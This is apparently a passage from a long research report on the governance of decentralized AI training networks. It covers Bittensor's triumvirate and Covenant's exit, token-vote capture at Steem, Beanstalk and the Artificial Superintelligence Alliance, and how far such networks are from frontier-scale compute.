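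Anyone can check the order and timing of the signatures on the ledger. Linking the infrastructure to Steeves is harder because it takes evidence from outside the ledger, and the site is anonymous. The fast signatures may also be innocent, since the keyholders could have discussed each upgrade privately and then signed together. Whether the other two ever refused to sign would be more telling. If Steeves had signed an upgrade and neither of them had followed, the ledger would show only his signature. It would not show any objections they raised privately before he signed.

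### The sell-off

TAO fell about 15%, from $338 to $285, within two hours of Dare's announcement. It recovered to $294 and then slid to around $262, 22% below its starting price. Gaspar and Index.vn (2026) put the fall at 24% and 25% respectively, and Index.vn adds that the loss in market value exceeded $650 million.

Covenant sold tokens too. Yellow reports that it sold 37,000 TAO, worth about $10.2 million. In *Breaking of the Covenant*, the newsletter writer macrozack describes the holdings as subnet tokens worth 37,000 TAO, which fits Gaspar's account that Covenant sold all its subnet tokens. Covenant probably traded them for TAO and then sold the TAO. The prices of its three subnets fell by as much as 40% almost at once. Dare had accused Steeves of using token sales as a weapon, but Covenant's own sale harmed investors in its subnets far more than Steeves's sales did.

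Many of Bittensor's supporters were angry about how Covenant left. Some complained that Dare had given the community no warning. Macrozack pointed out that Covenant left just after Covenant-72B had brought new investors to Bittensor and raised Templar's total value from $20 million to $100 million. Steeves called the exit a "deep betrayal" and accused Dare of trying to cause as much pain as possible. He also alleged that Dare wanted to use the model's success to raise money elsewhere. Gaspar says that AI wrote the whole exit post, which he thinks casts doubt on Covenant's motives.

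Covenant may have been right about the triumvirate even if it treated its investors badly. Its critics mostly attacked how it left, and Steeves did not answer the charge that matters most for who controls the network.

### What Covenant could take with it

Covenant left with its staff and its methods, and it could go on using Covenant-72B.

Covenant could not move its subnets to another network. Templar's subnet number, token pool and claim on new TAO exist only on Bittensor's ledger. Gaspar notes that Covenant would also have trouble bringing its miners along, since many of them may be anonymous. Because Covenant had published its code, other people could start again on Subnet 3, and by May they were training a one-billion-parameter model there, about a seventieth the size of Covenant-72B.

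Covenant could still collect income from Bittensor after leaving. According to Learn Bittensor's *Conviction*, the rules at the time let an owner abandon a subnet and keep collecting 18% of its emissions, and investors had no way to replace the owner.

### Making owners lock their tokens

Steeves proposed a fix, known as Locked Stake, on the night Covenant left. Subnet owners would lock up their tokens, and anyone could see in advance when an owner began to unlock them. Index.vn reports that Steeves said Dare had worked on the idea shortly before leaving the foundation.

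The first part went live in late May. In July the triumvirate's upgrade also let people take over subnets. Arbos (2026), in *The V431 Upgrade*, explains that locked tokens earn "conviction", a score that grows with time. After *t* days, a permanent lock has a conviction of

locked tokens × (1 − *e*^(−*t*/43)),

or 63% of the locked amount after 43 days and 86% after 86 days. Tokens locked in support of the current owner count in full immediately. Once a subnet was a year old and its total conviction passed 10% of its tokens, ownership went to whoever had the most conviction.

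Suppose a subnet has 3 million tokens. Its owner has locked 100,000, and a challenger locks 400,000. After 30 days the challenger's conviction reaches about 200,000. Together with the owner's 100,000, that equals 10% of the subnet's tokens, so the challenger takes over.

In August an upgrade stopped counting tokens that the protocol owned or that people had destroyed, which lowered the threshold by accident. Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) describes the repair later that month: a challenger now has to reach 18% alone. If a million of the example's tokens no longer count, the three versions of the rule compare like this:

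| Rule | Conviction needed | When the challenger takes over |
|---|---|---|
| July | 300,000 from everyone combined | After 30 days |
| First August version | 200,000 from everyone combined | After 12 days |
| Second August version | 360,000 from the challenger alone | After 99 days |

Investors can lock their tokens to support a subnet's current owner. Steeves argued that this would make a hostile takeover of an established subnet nearly impossible, according to The TAO Daily. Validators could also refuse to cooperate with a new owner, who would then hold the key to a subnet that doesn't work.

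Locking would have slowed Covenant's sale. By default, locked tokens become available gradually, with about 37% still locked after 130 days, so an owner could sell only about 5% of them in the first week. But the upgrade doesn't force owners to lock any tokens. An owner who locks none can still sell everything at once, and mainly risks losing the subnet to a challenger. Gaspar points out that owners could also get around a lock by selling their locked tokens privately.

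The new rules give token holders power over subnet owners such as Covenant, but none over the triumvirate. The keyholders rewrote the takeover rule twice in August, which changed the waiting time in the example from 30 days to 12 and then to 99.

### The promise of decentralized governance

In his February roadmap, Steeves promised fully decentralized governance by the end of 2026. In May he said a new voting system would arrive that summer and that the foundation would then dissolve. The TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* (Const is Steeves's online name) reports that Canadian lawyers found the planned dissolution unusual because chief executives are not supposed to want to destroy their companies.

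Under the plan in Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), a change would go through these steps:

1. One of up to 20 approved proposers submits it.
2. The triumvirate has seven days to vote. Unless two of its three members approve, the proposal fails.
3. Up to 32 reviewers then have between one and two days to respond. Sixteen seats go to the largest stakers and sixteen to the owners of the highest-priced subnets, and the seats change hands every 60 days.
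4. If 75% of the reviewers approve, the change takes effect immediately. If 51% object, it fails. Otherwise it takes effect when the time runs out.

With all 32 seats filled, 17 reviewers would have to object within two days to stop a change. If 16 objected and the other 16 didn't vote, the change would go through. The review would still limit the triumvirate's power, since large stakers and subnet owners could block its changes for the first time since the senate lost its vote.

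The triumvirate would still keep a lot of power. Reviewers could not propose anything, and any two members of the triumvirate could block a proposal, including one to replace them. Only the reviewers rotate in the August plan, whereas Gaspar understood Steeves's roadmap to mean that a rotating group of leading validators and subnet operators would replace the triumvirate.

The plan also missed its date. A draft documentation page, *Governance*, described the system as live from June 24, 2026, but Learn Bittensor warned on August 3 that Bittensor had not deployed it. As of mid-November, Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order* listed releases from July to October and several planned for later, but none of these introduced the voting system or nominated proof of stake. The triumvirate therefore probably still had its administrator rights at that point.

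Bittensor has made upgrades easier to check. Since July, each one has needed a signature from the automated system that builds the software as well as the triumvirate's approval, according to Rao Foundation's *Runtime 431 (proposed)*. Anyone can build the same code and compare the result byte for byte, which makes it harder for a keyholder to substitute different code unnoticed. But the automated system signs any code that passes its tests, so it doesn't block upgrades that implement a bad policy.

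The keyholders have had many upgrades to review. Bittensor lists eleven for July and August alone, including new formulas for emissions and the new rules on who owns a subnet. Token holders did not get a formal vote on any of them.

Control over the code has also changed hands. On April 2, a week before Covenant left, the foundation gave nine code repositories to a new organization called Latent 11, including the command-line program people use to manage their wallets. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) argues that the transfer, which the foundation presented as decentralization, put the network's only client software in one organization's hands. By July, developers were maintaining the ledger's code, the wallet tools and the documentation in a single repository under the name of another organization, the Rao Foundation. The 2024 theft showed how much harm one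 bad version of the wallet software can do, regardless of who signs the upgrades.

### Does a young network need an emergency brake?

Bittensor's documentation describes the triumvirate as useful for getting the network started, and the 2024 theft supports that view. A dozen senators in different time zones would have struggled to meet and vote within fifteen minutes, and the attacker would have kept emptying wallets in the meantime. Software this new will probably have more emergencies, and under the new plan, even an urgent upgrade could take effect immediately only if two members of the triumvirate and, with every seat filled, 24 of the 32 reviewers approved it.

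But stopping transfers for a few hours requires much less power than the triumvirate has. Bittensor's software already includes a safe mode that blocks most transaction types for a set period. A small emergency team could be allowed only to switch on that mode, and transfers would resume automatically unless a larger group voted to extend the halt. Changes to emissions or subnet ownership could wait for a proper vote, because delaying them would not cause losses of $14 million an hour.

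Even a limited power to halt the network carries some risk, because a court or government that could compel the emergency team could freeze everyone's tokens. The US Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 in a similar way, by writing to Anthropic. On Bittensor, a freeze would interrupt payments and scoring. Requiring signatures from people in several countries would make such an order harder to enforce but would also slow the response to a theft.

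Dissolving the foundation would not remove the power to halt the network or rewrite its rules. If the foundation closed before the new voting system started, the three keys would still work, and their holders would no longer answer to an employer.

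## When token votes are captured or disputed: Steem, Beanstalk and the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

Giving Bittensor's token holders a formal vote on upgrades would limit the three keyholders, but anyone with enough money can buy a token vote.

### What a majority costs

Suppose a network has 100 million tokens worth $2 each, and holders of 10% of them usually vote. Someone who buys slightly more than 10 million tokens from people who don't vote can then outvote everyone else. At $2 each, this costs about $20 million, a tenth of the tokens' total value. Buying from the usual voters would be cheaper, because each token bought adds a vote to the buyer's side and removes one from the other, so just over 5 million would be enough.

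The price would rise as the attacker bought. If all the tokens came from a single trading pool that worked like those on Bittensor's subnets and held 20 million tokens and $40 million, buying 10 million tokens would cost $40 million, rather than the $20 million they would cost at the starting price. But the attacker could buy slowly on several exchanges to limit the price rise, and could recover some of the money by selling the tokens after the vote.

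Turnout is often below 10%. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) found in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, that on average only 5% of all tokens took part in votes at 26 organizations. At that turnout, the price in the example falls to about $10 million. The attack makes a profit if the treasury holds more than the votes cost. In early 2024, the treasury of one project, Ampleforth, was worth five times as much as all the tokens eligible to vote, even excluding the treasury's holdings of Ampleforth's own token.

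Large projects are more expensive to attack. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) estimates that swinging most votes on the four platforms it examines would take hundreds of millions of dollars. But the three or four largest holders on these platforms could decide almost every vote, and winning them over might cost much less.

An attacker can also borrow tokens. Borrowing 10 million for a week at 5% annual interest would cost about $19,000, although the lender would want collateral worth at least as much as the tokens. If the attack ruins the network, the lender gets back tokens that are worth much less. Vitalik Buterin warned that borrowing separates votes from ownership in this way (FXStreet, 2021).

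Many DAOs count only tokens whose holders have assigned their votes to a delegate (or to themselves) before voting opens. An attacker therefore has to outvote only those tokens, and holders who never delegated cannot vote against the attack once they notice it. At six of the 26 organizations, at least one address held more tokens than had been delegated in total. At three, a single delegate already had a majority. Delegates may own few of the tokens they vote with, so a fall in the price hurts them less, but most are publicly known and have reputations to lose.

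Small holders have little reason to refuse a bribe. Suppose someone holds 1,000 tokens, worth $2,000, and would lose $1,000 if an attack succeeded. If their votes have a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the result, selling them costs 10 cents on average, so even a $1 bribe is worth taking. Every other small holder has the same incentive, which *Votes as buy orders* calls a tragedy of the commons. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) argues that no permissionless voting system can prevent vote buying.

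A group that contested votes at the lending service Compound in July 2024 used several of these methods. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group collected more than 680,000 tokens, less than 7% of the supply. It got most of them through exchanges over four months and borrowed the rest from Compound itself. Other holders thought it had about half as many. The group's first two proposals failed, and fewer people voted against each new one. On the third, it cast 82% of its votes in the last 34 minutes and won by fewer than 50,000 votes.

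### Steem: voting with customers' tokens

Steem is a blockchain whose best-known application, Steemit, resembles Reddit and pays authors in tokens. Token holders elect twenty block producers, who keep the ledger and can change its rules if 17 of them agree. In 2020 each holder could support up to 30 candidates, and the holder's whole stake counted for each one. A side with 51 tokens could therefore win all twenty seats against a side with 49.

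Early that year Justin Sun, the founder of the TRON blockchain, bought Steemit Inc., the company that had launched Steem. Steemit owned tokens it had created for itself at the start, about 20% of the supply according to *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) and 30% according to Feichtinger and colleagues. Steemit had promised not to vote with these tokens, but Sun had not, so the producers changed the software to stop the company's accounts from voting or moving tokens.

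On March 2, all twenty producers lost their seats within an hour, and their replacements immediately lifted the freeze. The first votes could not have come from Sun's frozen tokens. Li and colleagues found eight accounts that voted for the same candidates that day, either after years of not voting or for the first time. Three were the company's frozen accounts, and three belonged to the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, which voted with tokens they held for customers.

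Binance's chief executive said the exchange had taken no money and had thought this was a routine upgrade, according to The Block's *Tron takeover?* The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reports that Binance and Huobi soon withdrew their votes. Poloniex kept voting for about two and a half months. Buterin, quoted by DSHR's Blog (2020), called the episode a "de facto bribe attack". The bribe was the convenience of leaving tokens on an exchange, which gives the exchange their votes. Steem releases staked tokens in thirteen weekly portions, so the exchanges' votes tied up tokens that their customers might want back.

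Before the takeover, it took 49 voters to account for half of Steem's block production. Around March 2 it took two.

The former producers and their supporters left and, on March 20, launched Hive, a copy of the blockchain without the company's tokens. Binance and Huobi, whose votes had helped remove the producers less than three weeks earlier, supported the launch, according to cryptonewz's *Steem Hard Forks Today Over Fears of Justin Sun Power Grab* (2020). The number of voters behind half the blocks rose to 29 on Hive and fell to five on Steem. Neither chain got back to 49 in the following year.

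### Beanstalk: a majority for one transaction

The attacker who targeted Beanstalk in April 2022 needed a voting majority only for an instant, and used a flash loan. A program grants this kind of loan on condition that the borrower repays it within the same transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the ledger cancels everything done with the money. The lender therefore takes no risk and asks for no collateral, so someone with very little money can briefly control a billion dollars.

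Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a token meant to stay worth one dollar, and gave votes to people who deposited assets. In an emergency, a two-thirds majority could carry out a proposal immediately once it was 24 hours old. According to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, the attacker first deposited enough to make a proposal. It claimed to donate money to Ukraine but contained hidden code, as *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) explains. A day later, on April 17, the attacker did the rest in one transaction:

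1. Borrow about $1 billion.
2. Deposit it in Beanstalk, which gave the attacker about 80% of the votes.
3. Pass the proposal, which sent Beanstalk's assets to the attacker.
4. Repay the loan.

The attacker kept about $76 million. Most accounts put the total damage at $182 million, which probably includes Beanstalk's own tokens. The development team's account, *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (Beanstalk Farms, 2022), counts about $77 million in users' assets other than those tokens.

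The 24-hour wait applied to the proposal, but not to the tokens that voted on it. Anyone could have read the proposal's code that day, but it seemed little threat because the proposer had few votes. According to The Paypers, an auditor had checked Beanstalk's software before the developers added the vulnerable part. After the theft, which took one transaction, the developers switched off voting and paused the whole project. A few people had therefore been able to overrule the voters all along, but they acted too late to stop the theft.

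### Few holders, and often the same ones

An attacker may not need to buy a majority if a few holders already have one. Barbereau, Smethurst and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralised Finance’s timocratic governance*, studied nine projects in decentralized finance, which offers services such as lending and trading through smart contracts instead of banks. In August 2021, fewer than 100 addresses held a majority of the votes at eight of the nine. At one, UMA, five addresses had always been enough for a majority. This resembles Bittensor, where a few wallets hold most of the stake on a typical subnet.

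The exception was Synthetix, where it took more than 4,400 addresses to form a majority. It used quadratic voting, so some large holders may have split their tokens across addresses to get more votes. Two other projects tried to distribute their tokens fairly at launch by giving most of them to users, but ended up about as concentrated as the rest. In the final months of the study, only three projects had votes in which more than 1% of eligible addresses took part.

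Leaving out tokens held by exchanges and lending companies barely changed these results. Those companies had not voted during the study, but they could have. In October 2022 Binance delegated many of its customers' votes in the exchange Uniswap and said it had done so by accident.

Eisermann, Campajola and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration in governance control across decentralized finance protocols*, looked for addresses with large holdings in several projects at once. They found lasting links between projects, mostly through institutions or smart contracts that held significant shares of the tokens. Such links could undermine a requirement for joint consent. If a training run needed approval from three DAOs and one investment firm dominated all three, the firm could approve the run alone.

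### The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

In March 2024 three AI blockchain projects, Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol, agreed to combine their tokens. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), they wanted to create "the world's largest open source, independent AI research and development foundation". The firm noted that foundations behind such projects usually need a majority vote for major changes, though the voters may be all token holders or a smaller group.

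The projects put the merger to token holders, who approved it. Holders of SingularityNET's and Ocean's tokens could then exchange them for Fetch.ai's token, FET, at fixed rates, such as about 433 FET for 1,000 OCEAN. The exchange was optional, and the old tokens remained valid.

On October 9, 2025, the Ocean Protocol Foundation left the alliance "effective immediately" (The Block, *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*). It withdrew its directors and resigned from the alliance's company in Singapore, according to CryptoRank. Token holders had voted on joining, but the foundation announced the exit as already done. *Ocean Protocol Exits ASI Alliance* (Bùi, 2025) attributes the split to resistance to a single token and to the projects' diverging goals. Ocean said it had secured its own funding and would use some of its profits to buy back and destroy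 OCEAN tokens, which would tend to raise their price.

By then holders had converted 81% of all OCEAN, leaving about 270 million tokens at 37,334 addresses. That share may overstate how broadly holders supported the merger, because the blockchain analysis firm Bubblemaps, cited by Unchained, attributes the conversion of 661 million OCEAN to Ocean Protocol itself. If 270 million is 19% of the supply, the total is about 1.42 billion, and holders converted about 1.15 billion. On these figures, Ocean Protocol accounted for 57% of the conversions and had 47% of all OCEAN, enough to win any vote in which less than 93% of the tokens took part. With a holder that large, even a high turnout and a big majority would be poor evidence of what most holders wanted.

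The 661 million OCEAN became about 286 million FET, worth $191 million. By October 14, according to Bubblemaps, nearly 270 million of these, by then worth $120 million, had gone to Binance or to a firm that arranges private trades. People usually make such transfers to sell their tokens, but the transfers alone don't prove a sale.

Humayun Sheikh, Fetch.ai's chief executive, accused Ocean of making unauthorized and opaque transfers. He said he would pay for a class action, according to *Ocean Protocol’s Sudden Exit from ASI Alliance Triggers Legal Action* (Okoth, 2025). He also offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify the signers of OceanDAO's wallet and their connections to the foundation. After more than a year of partnership with Ocean, he apparently did not know who controlled one of the largest holdings in the alliance.

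On October 24, Cointelegraph reported that Ocean would return about $120 million in FET to settle the dispute, according to a post collected by Bubblemaps. It is unclear whether Ocean returned the tokens, or whether any lawsuit was still active in 2026.

The merger settled which token people would hold and the exchange rate for their old ones. Its terms gave holders no say over which models the projects would train, whose machines they would use, or who could run the results. Akash's holders come a little closer to having such a say because they vote on budgets that can pay for computing, but capturing that vote would not give anyone control over what the providers' machines run.

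Even if engineers built a lock that let a frontier training run start only after a token vote, a company that could afford the run could also afford to buy the vote. In the example at the start of this section, approval would cost about $20 million, and the buyer could sell most of the tokens afterward.

### Delays, vetoes and the right to leave

If a protocol counts only tokens that voters held before the proposal appeared, attackers can't use flash loans to win the vote, because those loans last for a single transaction. This rule would have protected Beanstalk, but not Compound, where the group had been buying tokens for months.

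Other delays come after the vote. Of the 24 DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' study that vote on a blockchain, nine carry out decisions immediately and the rest wait one to three days. The wait gives people time to withdraw their own money, but they cannot withdraw a shared treasury. Only four of the study's 48 DAOs protect themselves against last-minute votes, either by extending the vote or by allowing only votes against on the last day. Pahari and colleagues think such a rule would probably have saved Compound.

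Vetoes have the best record of stopping these attacks. Pahari and colleagues identify ten attacks in which someone acquired tokens to win a vote. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted party had the power to block the proposal. Compound has since given a trusted party this power. But a veto works only if someone notices the attack in time, and at Yuan Finance the party with a veto did not use it. A veto can also overrule a real majority. At the lending service Venus, most votes supported a proposal to hand control to a new team, which had promised $29 million in tokens to its supporters. The developers canceled the proposal, perhaps rightly.

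When a DAO has no veto, its members may have to improvise. In November 2023 an attacker bought enough tokens to take over what remained of Indexed Finance, a portfolio service. Its members had already proposed locking the treasury so nobody could ever use it. Their vote would finish before the attacker's, and the attacker settled for about $10,000.

Caps on each wallet's votes are weak because a large holder can use more wallets. Limiting how many candidates each token can support works better, since splitting tokens doesn't get around it. On Steem, an attacker needed 17 of the twenty elected seats, so the defenders could block changes by holding four. (This ignores a 21st seat that rotates among the runners-up.) With 30 votes per holder, the attacker needed only slightly more stake than the defenders. If each token could support just one candidate, the attacker would have to divide a stake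 *A* among 17 candidates while the defenders divided theirs, *D*, among four:

*A* ÷ 17 > *D* ÷ 4, so *A* > 4.25 × *D*

The attacker would then need 81% of the voting stake. Allowing up to four votes per token gives the same result, because the defenders need only four candidates. *Centralized Decentralization* (Jeong, 2020) likewise finds that reducing the number of votes helps only up to a point. The drawback is that anyone with slightly more than 19% of the voting stake could block every change.

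Freezing the attacker's tokens failed on Steem, but a similar move worked on the EOSIO blockchain in 2021, when its producers stopped the company that had launched it from transferring about 6% of all tokens to another firm. *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?*, by Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, attributes this success to EOSIO's greater resistance to takeovers.

The last defense is to leave. Members of NounsDAO who disagreed with the majority took their share of its treasury to a new organization, and Steem's former block producers copied the whole blockchain. People who leave an AI network can take published weights, as Covenant did when it left Bittensor, but they can't take a subnet's claim on new tokens.

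Leaving a network gives people an alternative supply but no veto over what happens on the network they left. Anyone who moved to Hive but kept tokens on Steem still depended on Steem's new producers. In May 2020 a change to Steem's software confiscated tokens from some users, and a legal letter on their behalf called it "planned theft", according to cryptonewz (2020).

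## How far these networks are from frontier scale, and what growth would mean for oversight

Taking over any of these networks would not have given anyone a frontier model. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. xAI's Grok 4 had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as the largest of those runs.

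A small network can make up for some of this by training for longer, so Epoch AI also compared speeds. The largest active network was Templar, the Bittensor subnet then training Covenant-72B. Epoch AI put it at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, about 1/300 of the 3 × 10²⁰ it estimated for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta.

The finished model suggests that the gap in speed was much wider. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. For Covenant-72B that comes to

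6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

The run took 6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes each, or 91 days of training, so it averaged about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. That is 1/15 of Epoch AI's figure for the network and 1/5,000 of its figure for Fairwater. Epoch AI may have counted the participants' chips at full speed, whereas its Fairwater estimate assumes that chips run at 30% of their peak.

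### How long catching up would take

Decentralized runs had been growing faster than frontier ones, by about 20-fold a year since 2020 compared with fivefold. The gap was therefore shrinking by a factor of four each year. Starting from 1,000, it would close after

log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5 years,

or at the end of 2030. Epoch AI's own answer is five and a half years, which corresponds to a starting gap of about 2,000. Either answer depends heavily on the growth rate. If decentralized runs grew only tenfold a year, catching up from 1,000 would take ten years, and at fivefold they would never catch up.

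Growing 20-fold is easier from a low base. Epoch AI counts a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, which implies that the early projects used around 10¹⁸ FLOP. One H100 could do that much computation in under an hour. To use 1,000 times Covenant-72B's training compute in the same 91 days, a network would need about 160,000 B200 chips instead of 160. At the prices in Own Your Mind, the chips alone would cost roughly $5 billion to $6 billion.

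Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second by Epoch AI's count, about twice the figure Long used. In 100 days, a network that fast could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That was frontier scale at the time of GPT-4, but it is 1/24 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Kryś and colleagues add that simulating proteins, as Folding@home does, is a very different workload from training AI, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale.

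Bitcoin suggests that decentralized networks could grow larger, though not as large as Long's comparison of electricity use implied. Epoch AI compares costs instead. Bitcoin's mining infrastructure is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for an AI site of about one gigawatt, because AI chips cost far more per watt. Such a site could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the compute used for Grok 4. But if frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in December 2025, it would exceed that amount by early 2027.

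A token network could also use hardware that others have already bought. Epoch AI estimated the world's AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, of which the largest data centers held about 300,000 each. If a tenth of the total were idle, it would equal about five of those data centers. But most of the hardware belongs to the same few cloud companies, and a token network would have to offer them more than their other customers do.

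Epoch AI concludes from the comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin that decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Training runs could also last longer, so the networks could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI thinks this leaves room for three to six years of growth at the current rate. That seems generous, because at 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. The networks would then run out of machines before they caught up with the frontier.

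Epoch AI therefore does not expect the networks to catch up this decade. Even if their growth doesn't slow, they would reach the frontier only around 2031, and they would probably struggle to get enough chips. With equal compute, they would still train weaker models. If a network of 10,000 workers needs six times the compute to match a centralized run, as Epoch AI's naive extrapolation suggests, catching up would take another 15 months at the same growth rates.

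### The runs of 2026

Twentyfold growth would have meant a decentralized run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026. Several projects announced records during the year, but mostly for parameter count, which is a poor guide to how much training a model has had.

Macrocosmos, a company that develops a training system on Bittensor's Subnet 9, trained a model with 100 billion parameters in mid-2026. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes it as the largest pretraining run over the open internet, to the company's knowledge. It did have more parameters than Covenant-72B. But it processed only 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth as many, before Macrocosmos stopped it after two days because of the cost. Its total was

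6 × 100 billion × 1.1 billion ≈ 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

about 1/700 of Covenant-72B's. At Orion's average speed of 9,000 tokens a second, getting through as much text as Covenant-72B would have taken nearly four years.

Macrocosmos meant the run as a test of the system, and it had some success. Like Pluralis, Macrocosmos split the model into stages, so each machine needed one A100, an older Nvidia chip that rents for as little as $1.25 an hour, while a machine that met Covenant's requirements cost about $50 an hour. The chips trained about 65% as fast as they would have in one data center. But Macrocosmos rented all 48 of them itself, from several providers in the United States, and has left admitting strangers for later.

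In May, Jon Durbin of Chutes, another Bittensor subnet, demonstrated training on a 176-billion-parameter model using four machines connected over the internet. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, calls this a proof point for frontier-scale training. It is evidence that four machines can hold a large model between them, but weaker evidence that they could finish training one.

A much larger open run uses no crypto tokens. Marin, a project that began at Stanford, is training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are active for each token, on about 18 trillion tokens of data. The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang donated the computing power, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The run uses eleven racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips and is planned to total about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over three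 months (Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026)). Marin has published its code, data recipe, training curves and failed experiments during the run. Pretraining was due to finish on December 1.

| Run | Approximate FLOP | Times smaller than Grok 4 | Who supplied the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | 7 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 | Macrocosmos, which rented them |
| Pluralis-8B | 3 × 10²² | 16,000 | Pluralis and outside contributors |
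| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 | Approved sponsors |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 | Anonymous participants |
| Marin (planned total) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 190 | One foundation |

One gift paid for more than five times as much training as Covenant-72B received, and none of these runs reached 10²⁵ FLOP. Covenant-72B didn't exceed the top of the range that Epoch AI gave in December 2025. This single slow year makes a catch-up around 2031 look less likely, but there are too few runs to prove that the trend has ended.

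The largest training runs have probably grown since then. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, but AI companies rarely publish their training compute. Another year of fivefold growth would put the largest runs at about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, about 5,000 times Covenant-72B's total.

The computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Fairwater Atlanta held the record in October 2025, with the equivalent of 370,000 H100s, and Meta's Prometheus site held it by late May 2026, with 760,000. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had the largest power capacity in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts that capacity at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

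### What became of the trillion-parameter run

Four days after Covenant left Bittensor in April 2026, Jacob Steeves had rebuilt Covenant's old subnet as Teutonic. He wrote that Covenant had needed the subnet's entire existence to reach 72 billion parameters, and announced, "We are going to train 1 Trillion" (TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*). BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* gave mid-to-late May as the date for the trillion-parameter run.

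A trillion-parameter model would have about 14 times as many parameters as Covenant-72B. With the same amount of text per parameter, it would also need 14 times as much text, so training it would take about 190 times as much compute. At Covenant's average speed, the run would last 47 years. A model that used only some of its parameters for each token would need less compute, but Steeves's schedule allowed about six weeks before the run began.

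The subnet instead finished a much smaller model in August. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* lists the model at 8.6 billion parameters, though its developers market it as 10 billion. This was the second step on Steeves's roadmap, which went from one billion to 10 billion, 100 billion and then a trillion.

Teutonic's miners compete to improve one model, known as the king, rather than training it together. Any miner can download the king, train it further with whatever data and machines they like, and submit the result as a challenger. The evaluator tests both models on the same passages of text. The challenger becomes the new king if its loss is lower by a set margin and a statistical test shows that luck is unlikely to explain the difference. Under the rules in April, the miner who submitted the king collected all of the subnet's emissions until another miner's model beat it.

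Over 70 days, challengers won 203 of these 2,163 contests. The other 91% of submissions added nothing to the model. More importantly for scale, the competition lets many people take turns but doesn't combine their machines. Each miner has to be able to train the whole model alone, so improving a trillion-parameter king would require something close to a data center.

Even so, Teutonic-I beat Covenant-72B on ten of eleven tests with about an eighth of the parameters, scoring 75.3% to 67.1% on MMLU. Better data may explain much of its lead. The developers have not named the twelve datasets they used for evaluation or documented checking them for test questions. Miners also chose their own training data, and could, for example, have used text written by a company's stronger model.

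Teutonic's next model will have about 110 billion parameters. Only about 7.3 billion will be active for each token, fewer than Teutonic-I has in total, so training it on the same text should take slightly less compute than training Teutonic-I. According to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a copy of the model's description, it still had random weights in late August, so training had not begun. Nothing suggests that the trillion-parameter run has started.

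### Companies can spread out too

Google DeepMind, which invented the DiLoCo method that most of these networks build on, has continued to improve it for Google's own use.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a version that divides the chips into separate "islands". In the original method, every worker waits for the others at each exchange, but the islands send their updates without waiting, so if one fails, the rest continue and it can rejoin later. DeepMind tested this by deliberately causing hardware failures. In simulations with frequent failures, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 27% for conventional training. Connecting eight data centers required 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth instead of 198.

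DeepMind also trained a real model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. Models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

Google can use the method to combine older and newer chips in one run and to use idle chips wherever they are. Gensyn and Long had hoped that cheap, idle hardware would give token networks an advantage, but Google already owns a lot of it and doesn't have to pay strangers or check their work. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to quickly adopt any useful innovation from decentralized training. If a better method doubles what both 160 scattered chips and 160,000 company-owned chips can do, the ratio between them stays at 1,000.

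Some methods do help small networks more. Covenant-72B could not have been trained without a technique that saves bandwidth, but such a technique does little for a company whose chips are all in one building. Epoch AI expects that slow connections will stop being the main obstacle for these networks. Their main problem would then be a shortage of chips, which better compression cannot fix.

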